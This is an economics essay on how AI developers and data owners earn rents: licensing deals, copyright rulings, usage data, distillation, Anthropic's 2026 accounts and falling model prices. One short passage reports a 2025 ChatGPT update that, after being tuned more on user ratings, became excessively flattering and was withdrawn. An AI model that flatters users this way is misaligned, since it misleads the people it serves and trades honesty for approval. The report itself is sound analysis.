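Data is non-rival, meaning that many developers can train on copies of the same archive. They bid against each other for chips because a chip rented by one is unavailable to the others. Once an archive exists, another copy costs its owner next to nothing, so almost any licence fee exceeds the minimum needed to keep the archive available. For a publisher that paid people to write the material, the fee is a quasi-rent and may only help to recover what it paid them.

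Fees are usually low because one archive can replace another. Suppose there are 1,000 archives of similar text, and a model trained on n of them is worth

V(n) = $10 billion × n / (n + 20).

The model is worth nothing without any archives and $9.8 billion with all 1,000. Leaving out one archive lowers that value by about $192,000, so the developer won't pay any one owner more than that. If all the owners negotiate separately and each gets the maximum, they collect a total of $192 million, or 2% of the model's value. If only 20 archives existed, leaving one out would cost the developer $128 million.

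If owners refused together, they could bargain for much more, because the developer would lose the whole $9.8 billion. But a boycott is hard to sustain, because the first archive is worth $476 million to a developer with no data, which gives each owner a strong reason to sell. Millions of website owners would also struggle to organise, and for most of them negotiating a contract would cost more than the fee.

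If a hospital network's records would raise a model's value by $500 million and have no substitute, the network can ask for close to $500 million. Because data is non-rival, the network can also sell the records to several developers, but each will pay less if its competitors have them too, since competition would pass much of the gain on to users. An exclusive licence can therefore bring in more than several ordinary ones.

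### Four kinds of data

The four tests of a durable rent give different answers for different kinds of data.

| Kind of data | Can a rival make an equal? | Substitutes | Can the owner exclude others? | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Yes, by copying the same pages | Very many | Only weakly | Slow, except for news |
| Licensed archives | Rarely | Many for general text, few for specialised records | Depends on paywalls and copyright | Slow for old material; new material keeps a feed valuable |
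| Expert-made tasks and feedback | Yes, by hiring similar experts | Other experts, some synthetic data | Yes, if the buyer keeps them secret | Fast, once models master the tasks |
| Records of a developer's own users | Only with many users of its own | Paid testers, experts, some synthetic data | Yes | Moderate, as products and habits change |

Public web text resembles Ricardo's best land, which earns no rent while it is still plentiful. Common Crawl, a non-profit, gives away copies of billions of pages. Website owners increasingly block the crawlers that AI companies use to copy pages, but blocking seldom earns them a fee because a developer loses almost nothing when an ordinary site does it.

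Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, report that OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. OpenAI also pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith $16 million a year, and Google pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year. Some buyers have paid by the unit, at $5,000 a title for HarperCollins books, €0.30 to €2 a track for music, and $1 to $4 a minute for video.

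The News Corp deal works out at about $50 million a year, less than 1% of the company's revenue. Even this probably overstates the archive's value for training, because such deals can also buy new articles, permission to show extracts to users, and protection from lawsuits. But buyers may underpay for data they can't judge in advance. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that buyers have to inspect a dataset to know its quality, but doing so gives them a chance to copy it.

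The money mostly goes to whoever controls access to the archive. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the original creators. HarperCollins splits its fee equally with authors, and journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* get 25% of its licensing revenue, a share they won through their union. Reddit had signed licences worth $203 million by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Jia and colleagues found that OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of their 73 deals, so sellers have few alternatives if OpenAI says no.

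Selling expert-made data has become a large business. Developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult tasks, model answers and marking schemes. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the annualised revenue of Mercor, a company that recruits such experts, at $450 million. According to press reports from 2025, its competitor Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion in 2024, and Scale AI had about $870 million.

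Little of this revenue is likely to be rent. If a developer pays $140 an hour for an expert who receives $100, the supplier's rent can come only from the remaining $40, which must also cover recruitment and quality checks. Suppliers are also easy to replace. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, OpenAI stopped working with the company and Google reportedly planned to do the same. Scale's competitors were ready to take the work. A few experts with very rare knowledge may earn a rent, in the form of much higher pay than they could get elsewhere, but only until models learn what those experts know.

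### How copyright law creates or removes a rent

When anyone can copy a text, its owner's ability to keep developers from using it depends largely on the law. American law allows fair use of protected works without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors, and two matter most here: whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose, and whether it harms the market for the original. If training is fair use, owners of publicly available text can charge only for convenience. If it isn't, they can charge for permission, though substitutes still limit the price.

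The first major ruling on language models came in June 2025 in Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit by three authors. Judge William Alsup held that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to settle the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval in July 2026. AP (2026) reports that the deal pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books and that authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them.

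The $3,000 is a penalty for how Anthropic got the books, so it is a poor guide to what training data is worth. Alsup also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. By that reasoning, a developer owes only the price of a copy. At $20 each, 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million, and the authors would have received their usual royalty on one copy of each book.

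Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria reached the same outcome in Kadrey v. Meta, a case brought by thirteen authors. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a summary on an authors' advocacy site, he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had produced no evidence of it. But he thought better evidence could win such a case, for instance evidence that a flood of AI-written books was cutting sales of human-written ones, so his ruling leaves authors with different prospects from Alsup's.

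An appeals court has since ruled for a data owner whose dataset was unusually hard to replace. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine for lawyers. It had about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright, but it lacked the headnotes in which editors at Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters service, summarise each point of law. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts that Thomson Reuters refused to license its content, and Ross then bought training material that a contractor had derived from the headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves emphasised that Ross used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and wanted to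 compete directly with Westlaw.

Thomson Reuters did not want to sell its data to a company that hoped to replace it. It earns its rent through Westlaw subscriptions, so published licence fees can leave out the most valuable datasets. But even this rent is vulnerable to substitutes, because today's language models can write passable summaries of judgments from the free originals.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court was wrong to protect the headnotes at all. Ross's system only retrieved passages from existing opinions and did not write new text, so the decision threatens specialised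 products trained on a direct competitor's material more than it threatens general chatbots.

In the biggest case, which is still undecided, Judge Sidney Stein in New York is considering whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of books and news articles. The case is a group of lawsuits by authors, *The New York Times* and other publishers. Sag, in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, notes that the ruling will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to Hendrix's count in November. In October he struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books displace human-written ones, after OpenAI alleged that the study's author had hidden a funding conflict. The author denies this (Albanese 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Losing the study may hurt the plaintiffs, since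 the writers who sued Meta failed to prove market harm.

Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing in one case, the judge called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims but let them try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

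Much of the argument before Stein concerns whether there is a market for training licences that unlicensed training could harm. The Copyright Alliance (2026) points to existing deals as proof that there is. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that licences bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit do not establish a broader market, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. The dispute is somewhat circular, because developers will pay for permission only if they think a court may require it. Each deal OpenAI signs also gives its opponents more evidence that a market exists.

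Publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. At Anthropic's rate of $3,000 a work, that would come to about $32 billion, though a court might count far fewer works or set a different amount. The US Department of Justice has sided with OpenAI on training, arguing that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese (2026), *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). A licensing requirement would give data owners a rent, but it could also give one to the largest developers, including those being sued, by protecting them from new competitors who are less able to afford the lawyers and the fees.

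### Does usage data keep the leader ahead?

Records of what users ask, accept and correct are the only kind of data a developer gets simply by being popular. Many people worry about a loop in which more users generate more records, the records improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) lists access to data among four chokepoints that large technology companies could use against rivals. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) goes further, arguing that control of data and compute has become decisive. Search engines are the usual precedent, and in 2025 an American court ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

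The loop keeps widening a lead only if extra records improve the model enough to win a growing share of users. Suppose a model's error rate falls by 7% each time its developer's usage data doubles. A leader with eight times as much data as its rival then makes about 20% fewer errors. If both double their data again, the gap is still 20%. It grows only if the better model draws users away fast enough to increase the leader's eightfold data advantage. A difference in price or a rival's better training method could easily outweigh this gap.

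There is good evidence that usage data can improve a particular product. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But Cursor is an application company that also sells access to other developers' models, so the company that deals directly with users may benefit more from such data than the model developer.

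User approval can also be a misleading guide. In April 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an update to one of its ChatGPT models. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

Contracts keep AI developers from training on some of the most useful records. The standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google bar training on customers' content unless the customer agrees. For example, a law firm's corrections to a draft contract might teach a model a great deal, but the developer normally can't train on them. Developers can still learn from consumers who allow it, and they can see which features businesses use and what they complain about. A customer might agree to share its data in return for a discount, and the largest developers could offer the best terms.

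Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, weakens the loop further. A model can attempt thousands of programming or mathematics problems and train on the attempts that pass an automatic check, without any users. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on this method for the reasoning model it released in January 2025, which came close to the best American models although the company had few users at the time. Marty and Warin consider such efficiency gains marginal, but they also cite Abbott and Marar, who argue that open data, data markets and synthetic data give start-ups enough to train on. For tasks that a program can check, the evidence supports Abbott and Marar. Usage data is harder to replace for tasks where success depends on taste or becomes clear only months later, as with a marketing plan. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think that synthetic data can't fully replace real data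 on unusual cases and new fields.

Usage data seems to give the leader a real but limited advantage. OpenAI has had many more consumer users than Anthropic ever since it launched ChatGPT, yet Anthropic's models have often been better at programming. That should have been difficult if data from more users made models much better, which in turn attracted more users.

### Will underpaid creators stop creating?

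Jia and colleagues warn that if creators get nothing, the supply of varied, high-quality data will shrink, hurting developers along with everyone else. Only six of the 73 deals they examined mentioned sharing revenue with contributors. Publishers in the OpenAI case make a related argument, that free use transfers value to companies that bore none of the cost or risk of producing the works.

The supply of some data has already fallen. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, dropped by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites where ChatGPT was less available. Stack Overflow never paid its contributors, and they left because people could ask a chatbot instead, so a licence fee paid to the site would not have brought them back.

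The main reply is that developers can pay for the data they lack, as they already do when they hire experts, and that most writers never depended on training fees. Few authors would decide whether to write a book based on a $2,500 share of a HarperCollins licence. Losing readers is a bigger threat to authors and newspapers, and training fees would have to be much larger to make up for that loss.

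Stronger property rights might not raise fees that far either. In the example of the 1,000 archives, every owner had a full right to refuse, and together they still got only 2% of the model's value. Separate licences would pay least to creators whose work resembles everyone else's, even if developers need a lot of it in total. Collective bargaining would raise payments, though it wouldn't by itself reward the people whose work adds the most.

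Developers benefit from a continued supply of good data, but non-rivalry also weakens their incentive to fund it. If one developer paid for more public reporting or open scientific data, its competitors could train on the results for free. Each developer will therefore tend to fund data it can keep to itself and leave the public supply to others.

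## What a developer earns on model weights before rivals catch up

Anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, which is also the main weakness of data as a source of income. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Producing a model's weights can cost a frontier developer billions of dollars. Whether the developer recovers that money, and how much profit it makes, depends largely on how long rivals take to catch up.

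### How weights do on the four tests

A developer can sell a model's answers without handing over the weights by running the model on computers it controls. Weights therefore mostly meet Teece's condition for secrecy, but the answers show how the model behaves, and rivals can learn from them.

Weights do worse on the other three tests. Competitors with enough chips and skilled staff can train a comparable model, often within a year. Older models and open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are good enough for many tasks, so they limit what a developer can charge for those tasks. Weights also lose value quickly. Nishball and colleagues report that Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $75 per million of output for Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. In November it released the better Opus 4.5 at a third of those prices.

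An investor note, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's abilities, at six to twelve months, though it expects the cost of switching to hold customers for longer. If a model's monthly earnings above running costs start at S and halve every h months, they add up to

total = S × h / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × S × h.

A model that starts out earning $500 million a month earns about $4.3 billion in total if its monthly earnings halve every six months, and $8.7 billion if they halve every twelve. If it cost $5 billion to develop, the developer loses about $0.7 billion in the first case and makes about $3.7 billion in the second.

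### How a lead leaks away

Rivals can shorten a lead through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that the first gains some of the second's abilities. The imitator sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own best reasoning model. The small model solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam, compared with 47.0% when it was trained by trial and error instead.

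Distillation doesn't transfer everything. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tests of knowledge and skill that their training examples hadn't covered. A rival therefore still needs a good model of its own to start from, and can most easily copy skills it can cover with many examples.

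Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each answer had 5,000 tokens, the exchanges would have cost about $2 million at Opus 4.5's output price. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the imitators gained. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

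Anthropic's share prospectus may give some indication of the scale of distillation. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an estimate that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. These customers may include distillers, but also fraudsters and many others.

Stealing a developer's weights would give a rival the whole model at once. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to attack them, from bribing staff to breaking into the hardware. The French developer Mistral lost control of a model in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer leaked it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. But a rival needs compute to run a stolen model,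 so while chips are scarce, stolen weights can improve its product without letting it serve many more customers.

Staff can take know-how to a competitor without stealing files. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids employees to take documents, but they keep their skills and their memory of which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Developers try to keep staff by granting them shares that they receive only if they stay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), Anthropic had $32.3 billion of such pay still to record as an expense at the end of September. That is about $6 million for each of its 5,300 employees.

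Published research spreads freely. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and competitors built their products on it. Sometimes a rival only has to know that a method works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 with few details and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Four months later, DeepSeek had a comparable model and published its method, which others then used.

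Such leaks are hard to add up, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose twelvefold in the year to September 2026.

### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its initial public offering, which gave outsiders their first detailed look at its finances. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. A week later the company added its third-quarter results (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), bringing revenue for the first nine months to $33.2 billion. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

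| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | $3.3bn | about 1.4 | −$1.7bn | −13% |
| Second | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 2.08 | +$1.0bn | 19% |
| Third | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 1.72 | −$0.6bn | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and Anthropic's matching of employees' charitable donations. It was 10% for the first half and works out at about 12% for the nine months. With these costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of about 4% of revenue over the nine months.

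*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell by about a sixth. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and that TechCrunch considered the fall more likely to be temporary than lasting.

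Anthropic didn't disclose the price difference, but a plausible one could explain most of the fall. If short-term compute cost 40% more, the quarter's compute would have cost about $8.5 billion at long-term prices, and the ratio would have been 2.0. Price cuts explain a little more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue, and without them the ratio would have been 1.77 instead of 1.72. Still, such temporary falls may recur for a company that has to buy compute at short notice whenever demand surges.

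The headline loss for the first half was far larger, at $80.7 billion. Of this, $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion for a note that converts into 10 million shares, each worth $100 at the time. If the shares rise to $300, the investor can claim shares worth $3 billion. The company records the $2 billion increase in the value of its debt as a loss, although it has paid out no cash. Existing shareholders do bear a real cost, because the noteholders will get part of the company for much less than it is now worth.

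Anthropic's operating loss in that half-year was only $693 million, and its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash. In the third quarter, changes in the value of notes and similar instruments again accounted for most of the net loss, $21.9 billion of $23.3 billion, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, so Anthropic had to report a bigger loss when investors expected it to earn more rent in future.

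OpenAI's most recent audited accounts cover 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.9 billion, or $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown to more than $25 billion by February 2026, and Anthropic's to more than $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The audited accounts predate most of the 2026 boom, so they can't show whether OpenAI's costs have since come closer to its revenue, as Anthropic's have.

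### Between a 70% margin and a 10% margin

Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to more than 70% since the start of the year. That estimate is compatible with an adjusted operating margin of 10% for the first half, because the two margins include different costs.

The higher figure covers only the compute that answers customers' requests. Nishball and colleagues attribute its rise mainly to cheaper production, because newer chips produce many more tokens per dollar and better software produces more tokens on the same chips. In their tests with an open-weight model, software improvements alone raised the output of a Blackwell chip about fourteenfold. Many customers also moved from Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet models to the more expensive Opus, so the average price per token rose even though Anthropic had cut Opus's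 price.

Less than a third of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half is estimated to have gone to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The table uses exactly a third, which slightly overstates the cost of serving and understates the cost of development.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of revenue |
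|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3bn | 100% |
| Compute for serving customers | −$3.0bn | 18% |
| Compute for research and training | −$5.9bn | 36% |
| Other costs, before share pay and donations | −$5.8bn | 35% |
| Adjusted operating profit | $1.6bn | 10% |
| Share pay and donations | −$2.3bn | 14% |
| Operating loss | −$0.7bn | −4% |

The first two rows imply a margin of 82% on serving customers, which fits the estimate of more than 70%. A full gross margin would be lower, because it would also subtract customer support and other direct costs. The remaining $5.8 billion probably includes large fees to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces. Staff costs excluding share pay were a smaller item, at about $0.6 billion in the third quarter, or 4% of revenue.

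Research and training therefore account for the largest part of the gap between the two margins. If Anthropic had stopped developing models at the start of 2026, its adjusted margin for the half-year could have been 46% instead of 10%, at least until customers began leaving for better models.

### Does each model repay its own development?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 interview that a developer can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. In his simplified example, a developer spends $100 million on a model that brings in $200 million the next year. That same year it spends $1 billion on a second model, which brings in $2 billion the year after, while the developer spends $10 billion on a third.

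| Year | Income from the current model | Spending on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $0.1bn | −$0.1bn |
| 2 | $0.2bn | $1bn | −$0.8bn |
| 3 | $2bn | $10bn | −$8bn |

More generally, if the model on sale cost C to develop and earns m times its cost, and the next model costs g times as much, then

company's result = (m − g) × C.

Here m is 2 and g is 10, so the loss is eight times C. If g fell to 1.5, the company would report a profit of half of C, even though its models would be no better as investments. A developer's annual loss may therefore reflect rapid growth in spending, and a profit may only mean that this growth has slowed.

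A weakness of the argument is that somebody has to pay for the last model in the series. In the example, the first two models make a combined profit of $1.1 billion, but if the third earns nothing, the developer loses $10 billion on it, about nine times that profit. Anthropic has already signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute, so it would struggle to cut its spending quickly if a model earned less than expected.

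The result also depends on which costs are counted against a model. The final training run is only a small part of the work. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models. A model can earn back the cost of its final training run and still fall far short of covering the research that made it possible.

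*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates OpenAI's income and costs from GPT-5 and the models offered alongside it, treated as one product, from GPT-5's launch in August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it in December. Revenue was about $6.1 billion and the compute to serve users cost about $3.2 billion, which left a gross profit of roughly $3 billion. Staff, marketing and administration cost about another $3.6 billion, resulting in a loss of about $0.7 billion before deducting Microsoft's share of the revenue. The gross profit was also less than the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before the launch, so GPT-5 probably did not repay its development, even ignoring staff and marketing costs.

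The test had to rely on leaked figures and rough estimates of how OpenAI's spending was spread over the year. It also counted four months of research as a cost of GPT-5, though some of that research must have helped later models. But four months is a short time to sell a flagship model, and a short sales life is one of the risks of the business.

Anthropic's 2026 accounts are more favourable. In the first half, revenue exceeded all costs except share pay and donations by about $7.5 billion. This can be compared with the cost of developing the models on sale if they came mostly out of research in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's whole compute bill for that period was about $5 billion. Caijing's growth rate implies a compute bill of $2.1 billion for the third quarter. For the fourth, TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026), a blog post, puts total 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion,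 which leaves about $2.1 billion of revenue for the quarter. At slightly less than 70 cents of revenue per dollar of compute, that quarter's compute must have cost about $3 billion.

If Anthropic's margin on serving customers was then 38%, as Nishball and colleagues estimated, about $2 billion of the $5 billion went to serving customers and $3 billion to development. In six months, the models on sale in early 2026 would have earned about two and a half times the cost of the compute used to develop them. Subtracting pay in shares and donations lowers the multiple to about 1.7. Including the cost of research salaries and data from 2025 would lower it further, but probably not below 1.

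Amodei's claim looks right for Anthropic in early 2026 and wrong for OpenAI in late 2025. OpenAI offered GPT-5 mainly to consumers, most of whom used it free, while Anthropic sold mainly to businesses just as AI agents became good enough to do long programming tasks. A model released at the right moment can earn back its cost several times over, but investors also have to fund the models that don't earn back theirs.

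### How much of this is rent

If a third of Anthropic's compute again served customers in the third quarter, revenue exceeded running costs by about $9 billion, or 53%. All of this is quasi-rent, because Anthropic would have kept its existing models on sale for much less. How much of it is also rent depends on how much development Anthropic must pay for to keep earning it.

Suppose first that all current development spending is necessary, because Anthropic would soon lose its customers if it spent less. Adjusted operating profit was $2.5 billion. Share pay is a real cost of keeping staff, and subtracting it leaves $1.4 billion. Investors also need a return. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up about $10 billion. Some lenders accepted 8.5% a year on debt that depends on Anthropic's payments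 and has no supplier's guarantee, but shareholders take much more risk. A 25% annual return on $10 billion is about $0.6 billion a quarter. The rent would then be about $0.8 billion, or 5% of revenue.

The other extreme is to count only the cost of the research behind the models Anthropic was selling. If a model takes six months to reach the market, that cost is the first quarter's development compute, about $2.2 billion, compared with $6.6 billion in the third quarter. The rent then rises to about $5.2 billion, or 30% of revenue.

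The lower estimate is probably closer, because competitors are also spending more and Anthropic has to increase its own spending to keep its position. But some of that spending is meant to win new customers and enter new markets, and Anthropic could cut it without losing existing customers. A reasonable guess is that about a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was rent, and that most of its remaining quasi-rent went into the next models.

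Even that rent may come partly from cheap compute contracts. Anthropic bought $4.9 billion of its third-quarter compute under longer commitments. If it had also paid 40% more for that compute, its costs would have risen by $2 billion, more than the lower estimate of $0.8 billion. Any developer with equally good contracts could have earned this money, whether or not its model was better.

Some of the rent also goes to employees. Anthropic's staff costs, including shares, were $1.7 billion for the quarter, or more than $100,000 a month per person. Anthropic has to pay most of this, since other developers would hire its researchers at similar pay. But for the industry as a whole, much of it is rent, because few of these people could earn nearly as much outside AI.

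Anthropic is also one of the industry's winners, so the average developer earns less than its accounts show. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was five times Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the first nine months of 2026, and other developers have spent billions on models that few people pay to use. Frontier developers as a group, including the failures, have probably earned no rent so far.

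Investors expect this to change. Tully reports that they were likely to value Anthropic at $1.8 to $2.0 trillion. If they want a return of 10% a year, even the lower valuation requires Anthropic to earn the equivalent of $180 billion a year indefinitely, more than two and a half times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

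## Whether competition between model developers will last

A valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic makes sense only if the company earns large profits for many years despite competition. Few products have ever fallen in price as quickly as AI models, which might suggest that it won't.

### How fast prices fall

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Within 18 months the company's GPT-5.6 Luna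 matched that score for $0.0004, a drop that Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts at roughly 725-fold. This is an extreme case, since a thirteenfold annual decline would have cut the price about 47-fold over the same period.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), from an MIT group, found that the cost of achieving a given test score fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year. The group took the lowest price on offer for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used to complete a test. This corrects for reasoning models, which may cost less per token but produce many more tokens. After discarding any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, the group estimated that the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% range 2.4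 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on a mathematics exam (5.3 to 25.9). For software engineering it had only 13 data points, too few to rule out that the cost hadn't fallen.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the decline came from competition. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so hosts should charge little above cost, and their prices should fall only as production gets cheaper. Part of that saving comes from hardware, which the group took to improve 1.43-fold a year, and the rest from better algorithms. If the price of a given score falls faster across all models than among open-weight ones, the difference suggests that developers' markups are shrinking. The group's estimates imply:

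fall in price = algorithms × hardware × markups

science: 5.3 ≈ 3.22 × 1.43 × 1.15

mathematics: 11.7 ≈ 3.28 × 1.43 × 2.49

The markup figures are uncertain because the ranges for open-weight models and for all models overlap heavily. On both tests, though, technology accounts for most of the decline. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this matters for forecasts because markups can shrink only until the price reaches the competitive level, whereas technology can keep improving.

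Prices across the whole market have fallen less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared 21,024 list prices with models' benchmark scores and found that the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no decline after January 2026. The price index in the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* fell nearly 80% in the 27 months to April 2026, or about 50% a year. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, put the decline at about 70% a year.

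| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks | 2023–2026 | 92% (thirteenfold) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score in science, mathematics and programming | April 2024 – November 2025 | 80–90% (five- to tenfold) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Token price at constant quality | 2024–2026 | about 70% |
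| OECD | Token price of language models at constant quality | January 2024 – April 2026 | about 50% |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant quality | January 2025 – July 2026 | about 40% |

The top two rows describe a customer who always moves to the cheapest model that can do the job. The other rows cover a wider range of models, many of which cost more than the cheapest that can do the same job. In every row, the price decline comes mainly from new models. Zhang and colleagues found that developers changed the price of a closed model already on sale in fewer than 5% of months. Half of the decline Zhu measured came in February and September 2025, when cheap entrants such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini joined the market.

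Using the best model has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a given test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending per question. Token prices for the best models have not fallen steadily either. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds in 2025, but in 2026 it announced Mythos at five times the new Opus price.

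A user whose task stays the same therefore gains quickly, while one who always needs the best model may pay more each year. Many users are in between because they give AI harder tasks as it improves. The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI could rise because agents use many more tokens per task. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, but his data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they don't contradict the thirteenfold estimate.

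### Falling prices and profit margins

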